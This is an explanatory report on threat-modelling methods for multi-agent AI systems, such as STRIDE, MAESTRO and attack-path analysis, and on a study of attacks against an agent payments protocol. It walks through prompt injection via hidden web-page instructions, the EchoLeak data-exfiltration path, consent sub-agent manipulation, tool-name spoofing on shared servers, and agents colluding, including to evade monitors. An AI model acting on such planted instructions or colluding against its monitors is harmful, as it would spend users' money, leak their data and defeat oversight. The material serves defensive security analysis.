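Buyers' and sellers' agents have partly opposed goals, but trade can still benefit both. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested this in a simulated market built mostly by Microsoft researchers, with up to 100 customers' agents and 300 businesses' agents. Customers wanted particular dishes or services and amenities such as parking. Their agents searched for businesses, asked questions, received offers and paid. The researchers scored each purchase from the customer's side:

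utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice the average price of what the customer wants. If a meal costs $20 on average, its value is $40, so a customer who needs parking and pays $18 for the right meal at a restaurant that has it gains $22. If the restaurant has no parking, the same purchase counts as an $18 loss.

When the software gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total. Results were worse with an ordinary search, but most of the commercial models still did better than a rule that chose the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignored amenities. The agents had an advantage over that rule because they could ask about parking.

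When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 used minimal reasoning in these tests, so it might have done better if it had reasoned more.

The agents also strongly favoured whichever business replied first. They accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and rarely accepted the third. If real agents behaved this way, a business could gain more by replying faster than by lowering its prices. The developer of a buying agent could reduce this bias by using ordinary software to collect offers for a fixed time and then show them to the model in random order.

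The agents in this market didn't learn from earlier sales, so the experiment couldn't show whether sellers would learn to keep prices high. There is evidence of such learning from simpler pricing algorithms, which many German petrol stations began using in 2017. A study cited in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* linked their adoption to a 28% rise in margins in markets with two competitors and an average rise of 9% across all markets with competition.

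Pricing algorithms can collude without exchanging a message. Each can observe its competitor's public price and learn that if it cuts its own price, the competitor will soon do the same and both will earn less. Pricing bots can also produce strange prices without colluding. In 2011, two simple bots on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook for about $24 million, which helped neither seller.

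The petrol stations didn't use language models, and the report found only a few studies of collusion among more advanced agents. It also warns that agents could collude to evade the systems that monitor them.

### Which of these failures STRIDE can name

STRIDE's six threat types describe breaches of security. They fit some of these failures well, even though nobody intended an attack:

| Failure | Closest STRIDE type | How well it fits |
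|---|---|---|
| An assistant reserves every table in town | Denial of service | Well: other customers can't get a table |
| An agent splits an order to avoid approval | Elevation of privilege | Well: it spends money without the approval it needed |
| Nobody can tell which agent changed a booking | Repudiation | Well: the record doesn't settle who acted |
| One agent's save erases another's change | Tampering | Partly: data is lost, but both agents had permission to edit it |
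| A misread number passes from agent to agent | None | Every agent used its own access as intended |
| An agent misunderstands a correct message | None | The sender and the message are both genuine |
| Several agents agree on the same mistake | None | No agent deceived another or exceeded its authority |
| The inventory and pricing agents work against each other | None | Each made a decision that it had permission to make |
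| Pricing algorithms keep prices high | None | Each seller sets its own price using public information |

Stretching "tampering" to cover the misread number would suggest the wrong response. A digital signature can prove that the forecasting agent sent "105K" and that nobody changed the message, but it can't show that the chart said "10.5K". To find such failures, the modeller also has to ask what happens if a genuine message is wrong, late or unclear, as hazard analysis does.

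Shared mistakes still matter for security when one agent's job is to check another. If both run on the same model, a hostile page that fools the first may also fool the checker. The threat model should record which model each agent uses, because two boxes in the diagram could otherwise look like two independent checks.

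## Methods for analysing several agents together

A modeller can check the parts of a system one at a time, in pairs, or along a whole path from a web page to a purchase. The choice affects which failures between agents the modeller is likely to find.

As an example, suppose a small company uses two agents to buy printer paper. The reader agent opens the supplier's page and reports the price, the delivery date and anything else that matters for the order. The order agent files the order using its login for the company's purchasing system. Both agents can read and change a supplier record, which holds details such as the usual quantity. The company normally buys 10 boxes at £20 each, and the office manager must approve any order above £500.

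On the supplier's page, a salesperson who earns commission has hidden an instruction for automated buyers to order 24 boxes and save that number as the usual quantity. The order would cost £480, so it wouldn't need the manager's approval.

### STRIDE by element and by interaction

In STRIDE per element, the analyst goes through a data-flow diagram one element at a time. A chart lists which of the six threat types to consider for each kind of element. For an external entity such as the supplier's website, the chart lists only spoofing and repudiation (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022, *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*). The analyst ends with a list of threats, each with a location, a type and a description of how it could happen.

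For the paper order, the list might include a lookalike supplier site, a stolen purchasing login and unauthorised changes to the supplier record. The analyst might also notice that the reader agent could obey hidden text. That threat looks minor because the reader agent can't buy anything and the order agent never opens a web page.

In STRIDE per interaction, the analyst uses the same diagram but examines an origin, a destination and the flow between them together:

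reader agent → report → order agent

This makes it easier to see that one agent handles text from strangers while the other has the authority to spend money. Under elevation of privilege, the analyst can ask whether a report could make the order agent buy something the manager didn't want. Under repudiation, the analyst can ask what happens if the order agent keeps no copy of the report, since nobody could then tell whether the figure of 24 came from the page or from one of the agents.

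But the supplier's page, where the instruction began, isn't part of this pair. An analyst who considers only the pair might have the reader agent sign its reports so that the order agent can check who sent them. The company would still get 24 boxes, because the signature on the reader agent's report would be valid.

Experiments haven't shown that people find more threats by looking at interactions. Tuma and Scandariato (2018), in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, had 110 master's students analyse a home monitoring system in 27 teams. The per-element teams found an average of 62% of the threats in their diagrams and the per-interaction teams 49%, a statistically significant difference. The per-interaction chart is longer and more complicated, which may have slowed those teams down.

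Mbaka and Tuma repeated the experiment with 45 students, nearly all in pairs:

| Average per team | Per element | Per interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 5.33 | 5.90 |
| Incorrect threats | 11.25 | 9.50 |
| Correct threats per hour | 2.5 | 3.57 |
| Share of reported threats that were correct | 40% | 43% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the results weren't close enough to show that the variants perform equally well. The replication didn't measure how many threats the teams missed, so it can't confirm or contradict the earlier gap of 62% to 49%.

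In both experiments, the students reported fewer repudiation and elevation-of-privilege threats than other types. These two types matter most on the link between the reader agent and the order agent. A team that models agents should probably spend extra time on them, whichever variant it uses.

### MAESTRO and the OWASP guide

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, introduced MAESTRO partly because STRIDE doesn't explicitly consider how AI agents affect one another. He found gaps for AI agents in five other established methods too. A MAESTRO analysis starts with a list of every component, which the analyst sorts into seven layers:

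| Layer | In the paper order | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The agents' language models | A model misreads the minimum order |
| 2. Data operations | The supplier record | The false quantity gets into the record |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The software that runs the agents and their tools | Page text reaches the order agent as an instruction |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The server | Another program on the server steals the login |
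| 5. Evaluation and observability | The order log and approval screen | The log has the order but not the page behind it |
| 6. Security and compliance | Access rules and the £500 limit | Several small orders avoid the limit |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The website, the manager and the purchasing system | A lookalike site poses as the supplier |

A community playbook, *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, expands this into ten phases. Before looking for threats, the analyst records how much risk the business can accept, draws the data flows and trust boundaries, considers likely attackers and follows valuable data through the system. The analyst then looks for threats in each layer and for chains that cross layers. In the later phases, the analyst plans responses, checks whether they exist in the code and records the remaining risk.

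The playbook has seven patterns for the cross-layer search. One is the confused deputy, which involves layers 3, 6 and 7. In the paper order example, the instruction starts on the supplier's website, the agents' software passes it on, and the order agent uses its login to spend an amount below the limit. In another pattern, a model's false statement enters stored data and leads an agent to misuse a tool. This can happen without an attacker, through a mistake that fits no STRIDE type. For example, the reader agent could misread the minimum order and save the wrong number, and the order agent could use it a month later.

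But the layers sort components by technology, which can hide differences between agents. Both agents' models go in layer 1 and the software that runs them goes in layer 3, so the table doesn't show that only one agent can spend money. The analyst still needs a diagram with a separate box for each agent. The playbook includes a data-flow diagram and instructs the analyst to trace which identity and privileges agents carry across each trust boundary.

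To decide which threats to deal with first, the analyst can use the playbook's formula:

priority = (severity × likelihood × missing protection) / cost

The playbook rates severity and likelihood in words, so the analyst has to choose numbers for them. Suppose two threats have the same missing protection and cost. On a scale of 1 to 4, a critical but unlikely threat scores 4 × 1 = 4, and a medium but likely one scores 2 × 3 = 6. If the analyst gives "critical" a value of 10 instead of 4, the order reverses. The formula can help sort a long list, but it isn't a reliable way to choose between two threats with similar scores.

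The playbook also has a simpler rule that every high or critical threat needs at least one measure to prevent it and one to detect it. A report with fields only for the price and date would keep the hidden instruction from reaching the order agent. If the instruction got through another way, an alert when the quantity doubles would catch it.

OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), from April of that year, applies OWASP's own list of agent threats to systems of several agents. The playbook's *Overview* explains that MAESTRO complements this list by giving analysts a structured way to search each layer. In each layer, the analyst also considers four features of agents:

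- They can respond differently to the same input.
- They act without approval for each step.
- They need identities of their own.
- They communicate with one another.

For the paper order, the third feature concerns whose name the purchasing system records. If it records only the manager's name, nobody can later tell which agent placed the order.

The guide's worked examples include an agent that handles expense claims and agents that use MCP. The playbook's *Case Studies* describes them as plausible scenarios based on common designs, so they illustrate the method but don't test it. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) proposed adding failures such as unsafe delegation and covert coordination between agents. Unsafe delegation might occur if the order agent created a sub-agent to track the delivery and also gave it the purchasing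 login.

Small teams that don't have time for the playbook's ten phases can use its *Quickstart*, which takes 30 minutes: ten for the main threats and five each for the business context, layers, trust boundaries and responses. But it has no separate step for threats that cross layers, which matter most when analysing several agents.

### Following an attack from start to finish

An analyst can also start with one attack and follow it through the whole system. In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, the security architect Christian Schneider (2026) argues for this approach using EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft Copilot that researchers disclosed in June 2025. An attacker sent an email containing invisible instructions. When the user later asked for a summary of recent emails, Copilot produced an image link containing private text, and the browser sent that text to the attacker by loading the image.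 Schneider shows that the mailbox, the search, the model and the tools could each pass a separate STRIDE review.

His method uses five zones: inputs, planning, tools, memory and messages between agents. The analyst assigns each component to a zone, lists the places where hostile content could enter, and follows a realistic attack from one of them. For the paper order, the path could be:

1. **Input:** The reader agent loads the page with the hidden instruction.
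2. **Planning:** It treats the instruction as a condition of sale and puts it in the report.
3. **Messages:** The order agent accepts the report because it came from the reader agent.
4. **Tools:** It orders 24 boxes for £480.
5. **Memory:** It saves 24 as the usual quantity, so the next order will be too large even if the supplier has cleaned up the page.

At each step, the analyst asks what could stop the attack and what would happen if that protection failed. The most serious paths then become attack trees, which break an attacker's goal down into the events it requires:

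```
The company buys paper it doesn't need
└─ ALL of these happen
   ├─ The instruction gets onto the page
   │  └─ EITHER a salesperson adds it
   │     OR someone hacks the site
   ├─ The reader agent passes it on
   ├─ The order agent follows it
   └─ The order goes through
      └─ EITHER it costs no more than £500
         OR the manager approves it without checking
```

The attack needs all four events, so preventing any one of them is enough. The analyst can also estimate how well several imperfect protections work together. Schneider's slides, *Every Component Passed Review*, use illustrative figures of about 85% for a filter that blocks hostile text and 70% for a safeguard that keeps an agent to its original goal. If the two fail independently, this share of attacks gets past both:

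0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, or 4.5%

But the texts that get past the filter may also be the ones that get past the safeguard. In the worst case, every attack that passes the filter also passes the safeguard, so 15% of attacks pass both.

The analyst next labels the events in the tree using OWASP's list of ten risks for agents, which helps in finding responses. In May 2026, OWASP published a table linking these risks to the requirements of AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. A developer can use it to see which requirements might cover each event. OWASP cautions that a linked requirement is relevant to the risk, but meeting it may not be enough.

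Schneider's final checks include the "lethal trifecta", the programmer Simon Willison's name for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can leak data if it follows a hostile instruction. In the paper order, the reader agent sees untrusted pages and can send web requests. The order agent has the company's private account details and can send messages to the supplier through its orders. If the analyst mistakenly counts the reader agent's report as trusted, neither agent appears to have all three. Under the rule in Schneider's slides, an agent is trusted only as much as its worst input, so the report would count as untrusted and the order agent would fail the check.

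This approach depends on the analyst choosing the right attacks to follow. The slides suggest imagining each agent as an adversary with a goal. For example, a hijacked reader agent might report a false minimum order to make the company spend more. This can reveal other attacks, but an analyst who always starts with an attacker may still miss ordinary mistakes. Schneider presents his method as an addition to STRIDE.

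The closest evidence on this kind of analysis comes from eSTRIDE, a variant of STRIDE in which analysts first identify valuable assets and then follow scenarios through an extended diagram. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) compared one team using STRIDE with one using eSTRIDE. The STRIDE team documented 27 threats, but 15 lacked the information needed to judge them. The other 12 were correct, and four were high-priority. The eSTRIDE team documented 13 threats, all correct, and eight were high-priority.

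In *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) extended this to two industrial case studies. Again, eSTRIDE users found about the same number of threats in the same time but twice as many high-priority ones. Two case studies are too few to estimate the advantage reliably. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of following scenarios, because eSTRIDE has analysts consider assets and priorities as they work.

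### Automated tools

Some tools list threats automatically. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) describes one that adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection. The user supplies an image of the system diagram. Three models that can interpret images each list threats, and OpenAI's gpt-oss combines their answers into one threat model with suggested responses.

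Bandara and colleagues trained the image models on about 1,200 automatically generated examples. They measured how closely the models' answers matched the examples during training and compared sample answers from before and after. On one sample diagram, a Llama model listed one threat before training and three afterwards. They describe the tool as accurate, but they don't report what share of threats it found, how many false alarms it raised or how it compared with human analysts. They also saw signs of overfitting, so the models may do worse on diagrams unlike those in training.

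*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) uses a more informative test. It runs two other tools on applications with deliberate flaws and counts how many of the flaws are covered by the threats each tool identifies. Researchers could test ASTRIDE the same way by building groups of agents with deliberate flaws.

Threat-modelling tools can also work from code. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes TITO, which sorts threats into MAESTRO's layers as part of developers' automated code checks. TITO can keep a threat model current as the product changes, but the company that buys paper couldn't use it on an outside supplier's agent without access to that agent's code.

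### Do data-flow diagrams help analysts?

Experiments on data-flow diagrams have had mixed results, partly because participants were given different tasks in different experiments. In *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, Simon Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) gave 24 master's students two similar applications, each made up of many small services. Every student analysed one application using its source code and a short description, and the other using the same kinds of material plus an annotated data-flow diagram. Students scored an average of 6.75 out of 9 with the diagram and 4.79 without it, a 41% improvement.

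The questions were factual, such as whether connections were encrypted and which service handled authorisation. The diagrams had annotations for such security features. The experiment therefore shows that a well-labelled diagram helps people find information about a system, but not that it helps them think of threats.

Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, tested whether people could tell real threats from invented ones. This was a pilot for a registered report, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting the main data. The 41 students each received ten real and ten invented threats to two software systems. Some also received a diagram, access to ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, or both:

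| Help given | Real threats accepted | Invented threats accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| ChatGPT | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Diagram and ChatGPT | 8.1 | 7.4 |

The students without a diagram accepted more of the real threats, although the difference only just reached statistical significance. Mbaka and Tuma concluded that having a diagram was not strongly linked to recognising real threats. The pilot had only about ten students in each group, too few to show that diagrams are harmful. The students who used ChatGPT all accepted its first advice, which may explain why they accepted more invented threats.

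A larger experiment with 98 students in two countries also found no clear benefit. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), participants considered data-flow diagrams more useful when they also had sequence diagrams, which show the order of messages. But with both kinds available, the data-flow diagrams had no significant effect on how well participants judged the threats.

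Without a diagram, it is easier to check a known threat than to find a new threat. In the 2024 pilot, each threat came with a description, its assumptions and the affected components, so the students already knew where to look. An analyst who has to discover that the supplier's page can influence the order agent starts with much less information. These experiments therefore do not show whether a multi-agent diagram would help analysts find threats.

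### What a fixed diagram can't show

Better labels can fix some weaknesses of data-flow diagrams. Sion, Yskout and colleagues point out in *Security Threat Modeling* (2020) that the usual notation doesn't distinguish data that a program treats as data from data it treats as code. In the paper order, the arrow marked "report" looks the same whether the order agent copies a price from the report or follows a sentence in it. A trust boundary can also be ambiguous, because it may mark a change in privileges, the limit of an attacker's reach or the edge of a local network. The modeller can write the intended meaning beside the line, but too many labels would take away the simplicity that makes these diagrams popular.

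However detailed the diagram is, it also doesn't show when messages arrive, how behaviour varies between runs, what happens after many interactions, or which agents join while the system is running.

**Hazard analysis** can reveal harmful actions that involve no attacker. One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT. The analyst starts with the losses to avoid, such as paying for unwanted paper, and the conditions that could lead to them. The next step is a diagram of who or what controls each action and what feedback they receive. The analyst then considers four ways each action could be unsafe:

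| How the action could be unsafe | Filing a paper order |
|---|---|
| It doesn't happen when needed | The page won't load, so the agent orders nothing and the paper runs out |
| It happens when it shouldn't | The agent orders 24 boxes because the reader agent misread the page |
| It happens too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent files the order before the manager's correction arrives |
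| It stops too soon or continues too long | A repeat order continues after the office closes |

Finally, the analyst looks for causes. The order agent might have an old stock count, or the manager might not receive confirmation of small orders. STPA covers mistakes that don't fit any of STRIDE's threat types, but it doesn't estimate how often they will happen.

**Sequence diagrams** make timing problems easier to see. Each person, agent or system has its own column, and time runs down the page. The analyst can draw the manager's correction leaving before the order but arriving after it. A data-flow diagram would show both messages as arrows, without their timing. Each sequence diagram normally covers one course of events, so the analyst should also draw cases where messages arrive late, twice or not at all.

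**Staged testing** is the most direct way to measure behaviour that varies between runs. The developers could test the paper order in four stages:

1. They use copies of supplier pages and a fake purchasing system, and plant errors and hostile text.
2. They let the reader agent visit real pages but keep the fake purchasing system.
3. They allow real orders, with the manager approving each one.
4. They let the agents place small orders without approval.

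They need to repeat each test many times. Suppose 100 independent runs produce no failures. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the value of *p* for which:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

This gives a *p* of about 3%. If the company places 1,000 orders a year, about 30 could still be bad. The estimate applies only to the models and situations tested, so the developers should return to the first stage when they change a model.

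**Simulation** can show what happens when agents deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose the supplier has a pricing agent that raises the price by 5% after every unusually large order. The company's order agent expects further increases, so it orders 10% more each time. Neither change looks alarming on its own. After eight rounds, the cost of an order has risen from £200 to:

£200 × (1.05 × 1.10)⁸ ≈ £633

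The manager would not have to approve an order until the seventh increase brought it to about £548. The data-flow diagram would stay the same throughout.

A simulation is only as good as its assumptions about the other side, such as whether the supplier's agent learns from earlier sales.

**Run-time records** can show which agents joined after the developers drew the diagram. If the order agent creates a sub-agent to track the delivery, the software can record which agent created it, which logins and notes it received, and when it stopped. The software can also attach a task number and the original source to each message. The developers can then draw a diagram of a particular run and compare it with their plan to see, for example, whether the tracking agent received the purchasing login.

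A monitor can use the same records to stop a harmful action before it takes effect. Christian Schneider recommends in his slides comparing the whole sequence of actions with the user's original request, because each action may look normal on its own. In the paper order, the monitor could detect that the manager asked for the usual restock but the quantity changed from 10 to 24 after the reader agent visited the supplier's page.

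These records can contain private data, so they need protection too. The only trace of the supplier's pricing agent in them would be a series of rising prices.

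## A test on agent payments: what a multi-agent analysis found

A study of agent payments is the closest available test of whether analysts find more threats when they model several agents instead of one. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) used MAESTRO to analyse the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), Google's standard for AI agents that shop and pay on a user's behalf. They considered designs with one agent on each side of a sale and designs with several, then compared their list of threats with the output of an automated STRIDE tool.

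Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. In *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, Google announced the protocol's transfer to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that creates open standards. A working group there, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is developing payment specifications from AP2 and a Mastercard contribution.

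### Roles and signed mandates

AP2 divides a purchase among five roles, although one company can play several of them:

| Role | Job | Can it use a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, fills the cart and makes the purchase | Yes, normally |
| Merchant | Supplies the checkout and completes the sale | Yes |
| Credential provider | Releases a payment credential for this purchase only | Yes |
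| Payment processor | Takes the payment for the merchant | Yes |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user what they are approving and obtains their consent | No |

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats any agent that communicates through a language model as a potential attacker, so it relies on mandates, which are signed records of what the user has authorised. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular cart of goods. The Payment Mandate shows the credential provider and the payment processor that the agent may pay for it.

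The merchant signs the finished checkout before anyone signs a mandate for a specific purchase. Both mandates then include a hash of it, a short code that changes if anything in the checkout changes, so an attacker can't apply the user's approval for one cart to another.

If the user is present, they approve the finished purchase on the trusted surface. If they want the agent to buy without them, they approve limits in advance, such as a maximum price and a list of sellers the agent may pay. AP2 calls these limits open mandates. The agent later uses its own key to sign closed mandates for a specific purchase, and the companies that receive them check that the purchase is within the limits.

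The signatures don't cover the product pages, tool results and messages that the agent reads before it writes a mandate. If a merchant misleads the agent at that stage, every signature can be valid on a purchase the user never wanted.

### Five designs, and where the number of agents didn't matter

AP2 leaves developers to decide how many agents each side uses and whether the two sides share tools. To keep the number of designs manageable, Aviv and colleagues gave a design its own class only if it introduced at least one of these:

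- a new trust boundary between roles
- a new set of shared state
- a new place where tools run
- a path by which a compromise could reach a different set of roles.

Each new class also had to expose at least one threat that no existing class exposed. If a design merely combined the features of existing classes and had no further threats, it counted as a composition and got no class. The rule produced five classes:

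| Class | Design |
|---|---|
| One agent per side | The shopping agent and the merchant's agent exchange messages through A2A |
| Separate tool servers | Each side's agent also has its own MCP server, and the servers share nothing |
| Several agents per side | Each side divides its work among sub-agents, such as one for buying and one for consent |
| Marketplace | The shopping agent deals with one marketplace, which passes orders to sellers behind it |
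| Shared tool server | Both sides use the same MCP server |

Even the first design has two agents with different principals, so its diagram already needs a process for each. The analysis can therefore show what changes when each side divides its own work among several agents, but not what a modeller misses by leaving out the other side's agent.

Dividing the work among sub-agents has its own class because a malicious sub-agent can influence the others and the orchestrator can coordinate them badly. Elsewhere, the number of agents didn't affect the classes. Adding separate tool servers to the design with sub-agents produced a composition rather than a new class. In a marketplace, using many internal agents instead of one changes how far a compromise spreads, but the important boundary is between the marketplace and the sellers the user can't see. Whoever controls a shared tool server can interfere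 with both sides of the sale, however many agents each side has.

These decisions are only as reliable as the list of threats they are based on. If the researchers overlooked a threat that exists only when sub-agents and tool servers occur together, they would have wrongly classed that design as a composition. AP2's specification also has no rules for a shopping agent that passes its mandate to another shopping agent.

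### A $50 camera and an $80 authorisation

Aviv and colleagues demonstrated five attacks on a system they built themselves, since nobody had released a complete AP2 deployment. The demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but they don't measure how often the attacks would succeed against real products.

In one, a user wants a camera for no more than $50 and plans to be away when the agent buys it. The shopping agent has a consent sub-agent, which compares each proposed mandate with the user's request. It is prompted to raise an alarm if the amount exceeds the user's limit or a restriction is missing. Then a software update changes the prompt, and the sub-agent starts accepting such differences when the circumstances seem to justify them.

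A dishonest merchant takes advantage of this in four steps:

1. Its catalogue claims that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and that the checkout will determine who receives the money.
2. Its quote tool returns a price range of $50 to $80 and names no recipient. The shopping agent's software copies this into an open mandate with an $80 maximum and no restriction on who gets paid.
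3. The consent sub-agent accepts the merchant's explanation and raises no alarm. The trusted surface shows the user an expected price of $50 and describes the rest as headroom for the checkout, so the user approves.
4. The merchant charges $80 for the camera. The price is within the signed limit, and the shopping agent signs the closed mandates.

The merchant doesn't have to cause the change to the prompt. It only has to find a shopping agent that already has the weakness.

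According to Aviv and colleagues, the attack needs all three of its parts: the changed prompt, the misleading catalogue and the altered tool result. Ordinary software could enforce the user's limit in place of the consent sub-agent. The shopping agent could treat merchants' text as information about prices and never as a reason to raise a limit. The trusted surface could reject any maximum above the amount the user requested.

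A single shopping agent with the same changed prompt might have accepted the same excuse. The separate sub-agent makes the failure harder to notice because it looks like an independent check, so the user is reassured when it raises no objection. A multi-agent diagram would show that the merchant's text also reaches this sub-agent.

The camera attack also exposes a weakness in using the class rule to decide what to draw. The attack needs both a consent sub-agent and a tool server, and no class covers that combination. Someone who drew the two classes separately could find every part of the attack, but neither diagram would show the whole path.

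### Two rivals on one tool server

In another demonstration, a camera store and its largest competitor sell through the same payments platform. Shopping agents, merchants' agents and the credential provider all reach their tools through one shared layer, and the competitor runs one of the servers on that layer.

Shopping agents usually get prices from a tool called "checkout.quote". The competitor registers a tool called "checkout.quote_v2", and some agents send their requests to it instead. It returns the right prices, so nobody notices. But each request also gives the competitor the identifiers of a live transaction and its cart, along with the amounts.

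The competitor then uses a real transaction identifier to call tools at the credential provider that only certain roles should be able to use. The provider checks the call's connection, which belongs to a legitimate merchant, but not the caller's role in the transaction, so it carries out the request. The records name only the platform, so an investigator couldn't tell from them which company made the call.

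Developers can prevent the first half of this attack by linking each tool name to one server at the start of a session. They can address the second half by requiring every call to carry a signature that identifies the caller, its role and the transaction.

A modeller would find this attack by drawing the shared tool layer and noting who runs each server and who may call it. Giving each sub-agent its own box in the diagram wouldn't reveal the attack, because sub-agents play no part in it.

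### Which serious threats need several agents on one side

The full catalogue contains 48 threats. For each, Aviv and colleagues recorded who might carry it out, which part of the system they would attack, what access they would need and what they would gain. They rated eight threats as High in at least one of the five designs:

| High threat | What the attack depends on |
|---|---|
| Sub-agent prompt drift | A sub-agent whose instructions have changed between releases |
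| Context poisoning | An agent that reads misleading text before it prepares a mandate |
| Tool argument manipulation | Software that turns a tool's output into the terms of a mandate |
| Tool confusion between servers | Similar tool names on different servers |
| Caller-role confusion | A shared service that doesn't check the caller's role |
| Failure to separate tenants | A credential provider that stores several merchants' data together |
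| Protocol downgrade | A shopping agent that accepts a lookalike address |
| Risk-data poisoning | Payment companies that trust a risk score written by the shopping agent |

Only sub-agent prompt drift inherently requires several agents on one side. The first three threats in the table make up the camera attack, and the next two make up the attack through the shared tools.

The other three each have a demonstration. In one, a small merchant sends transaction references it has collected to a credential provider, which returns a payment token that belongs to a rival's customer. In another, the shopping agent searches for a merchant, and an attacker replies with an address in which the digit "1" replaces the letter "l". This connects the agent to a server that supports only the old version of AP2, which lacks the newer defences against replay. In the last, a fraudster with a stolen card runs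 their own shopping agent and has it report that the cardholder has already passed an extra identity check.

Going by the paper's descriptions, only three of the 48 threats explicitly involve sub-agents. One is prompt drift, and another is a gap in proving which sub-agent had the authority to act. In the third, sub-agents in a chain each act validly, but their actions together produce a mandate that goes beyond what the user wanted. This is the same kind of failure as in the three-agent calendar example.

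Such chains may be hard to find automatically. Aviv and colleagues also built a scanner that inspects an AP2 system's code, uses a language model to compare what each role expects from the same transaction, and attacks a test copy. In the design with sub-agents, the full scanner found three of five planted threats in every run, but never the chain of valid actions or the context poisoning. Only the comparison between roles found the gap in proving a sub-agent's authority. The test had just 18 planted cases across four designs, so these results are a weak guide to how the scanner would do elsewhere.

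### How much an extra agent adds to a risk score

Some threats can arise without sub-agents but could get worse with them. One is replay, in which an attacker uses a valid mandate more than once. Several agents could reuse the mandate at the same time, while a single agent would have to reuse it one purchase at a time.

To measure the difference, Aviv and colleagues used version 0.5 of OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System. It starts from a base score for the severity of the flaw, using CVSS, the usual 10-point scale for software vulnerabilities. It then scores ten features of AI agents, including autonomy, memory and interaction with other agents, as 0, 0.5 or 1. With no defences in place, the formula is:

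score = (base score + sum of agent features) / 2 × 0.97

The 0.97 reflects the fact that the evidence comes from demonstrations, not real attacks. Replay has a base score of 8.9. Its agent features add up to 4.0 with one agent per side, and having several agents raises the interaction feature from 0 to 1:

- One agent: (8.9 + 4.0) / 2 × 0.97 ≈ 6.3
- Several agents: (8.9 + 5.0) / 2 × 0.97 ≈ 6.7

Both scores fall in the Medium band, which runs from 4.0 to 6.9, so a developer who sets priorities by band would treat the two designs alike.

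However, the small difference comes mostly from the formula. Interaction is one of ten features and adds at most 1 / 2 × 0.97, or about half a point. That could still move a threat from 6.6 to 7.1 and into the High band, but the difference doesn't measure how much more money several agents could steal.

OWASP has since changed the formula. In version 0.8, the base score is the minimum, and the agent features close part of the gap between it and 10:

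score = base score + (10 − base score) × (sum of agent features / 10) × 0.97

One of the ten features differs in the new version. If the sums still stay the same, replay scores about 9.3 with one agent and 9.4 with several, both Critical. OWASP advises assessors to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so the extra agents again don't change the priority.

The new formula changes which threats look most serious. Under the old one, context poisoning scored 7.2 and was High, while replay wasn't on the list of eight threats. With the same inputs, context poisoning now scores 9.4, the same as replay among several agents. A developer who used only the High threats to decide which parts of the system to draw could therefore choose different parts depending on the version.

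One rater produced the original scores, and eight independent experts then rated samples of the threats. Their answers led to the same band as the original score in 111 of 120 cases. This shows that experts apply the scoring instructions fairly consistently, but it isn't evidence that the scores predict real harm.

### What an automated STRIDE analysis missed

Aviv and colleagues compared MAESTRO with STRIDE GPT, an open-source tool in which a language model reads a description of a system and lists threats under the six STRIDE types. They ran STRIDE GPT once for each of the five designs, changing only the description of the architecture.

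The tool produced 24 threats each for the design with one agent per side, the design with several, and both designs with tool servers. It produced 28 for the marketplace, for a total of 124. A second language model then looked for each of the 48 catalogue threats in the combined output. It could count several rows together as a match, and the researchers checked every match by hand.

After one correction, 19 threats had a full match and 13 had a partial match, where the core of the threat was present but some detail specific to AP2 was missing or too general. The other 16 had no match. Two outside annotators with experience building multi-agent systems reviewed those 16. They disagreed about one at first, but finally labeled all 16 as valid threats distinct from the 32 matched ones.

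The list didn't get longer when the researchers added agents, but this probably reflects the tool's design more than STRIDE's ability to account for the extra agents. An earlier version of the tool's prompt asked for three or four threats under each of the six STRIDE types, which gives up to 24. *AegisShield* (2025) describes a similar tool that generates three per type, which gives 18 for any system. If the tool has a target of this kind, a more complicated system can change which threats it lists without making the list much longer. The content of the rows would be more informative than their number, but the paper pools the matches from all five runs, so we can't tell from them what the extra agents changed.

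With one run per design, the test also can't separate the effect of the design from ordinary variation in the model's answers. Another run on the same description might have found some of the 16 unmatched threats and missed some of the 32 it had matched. A person using STRIDE might do better or worse than the language model.

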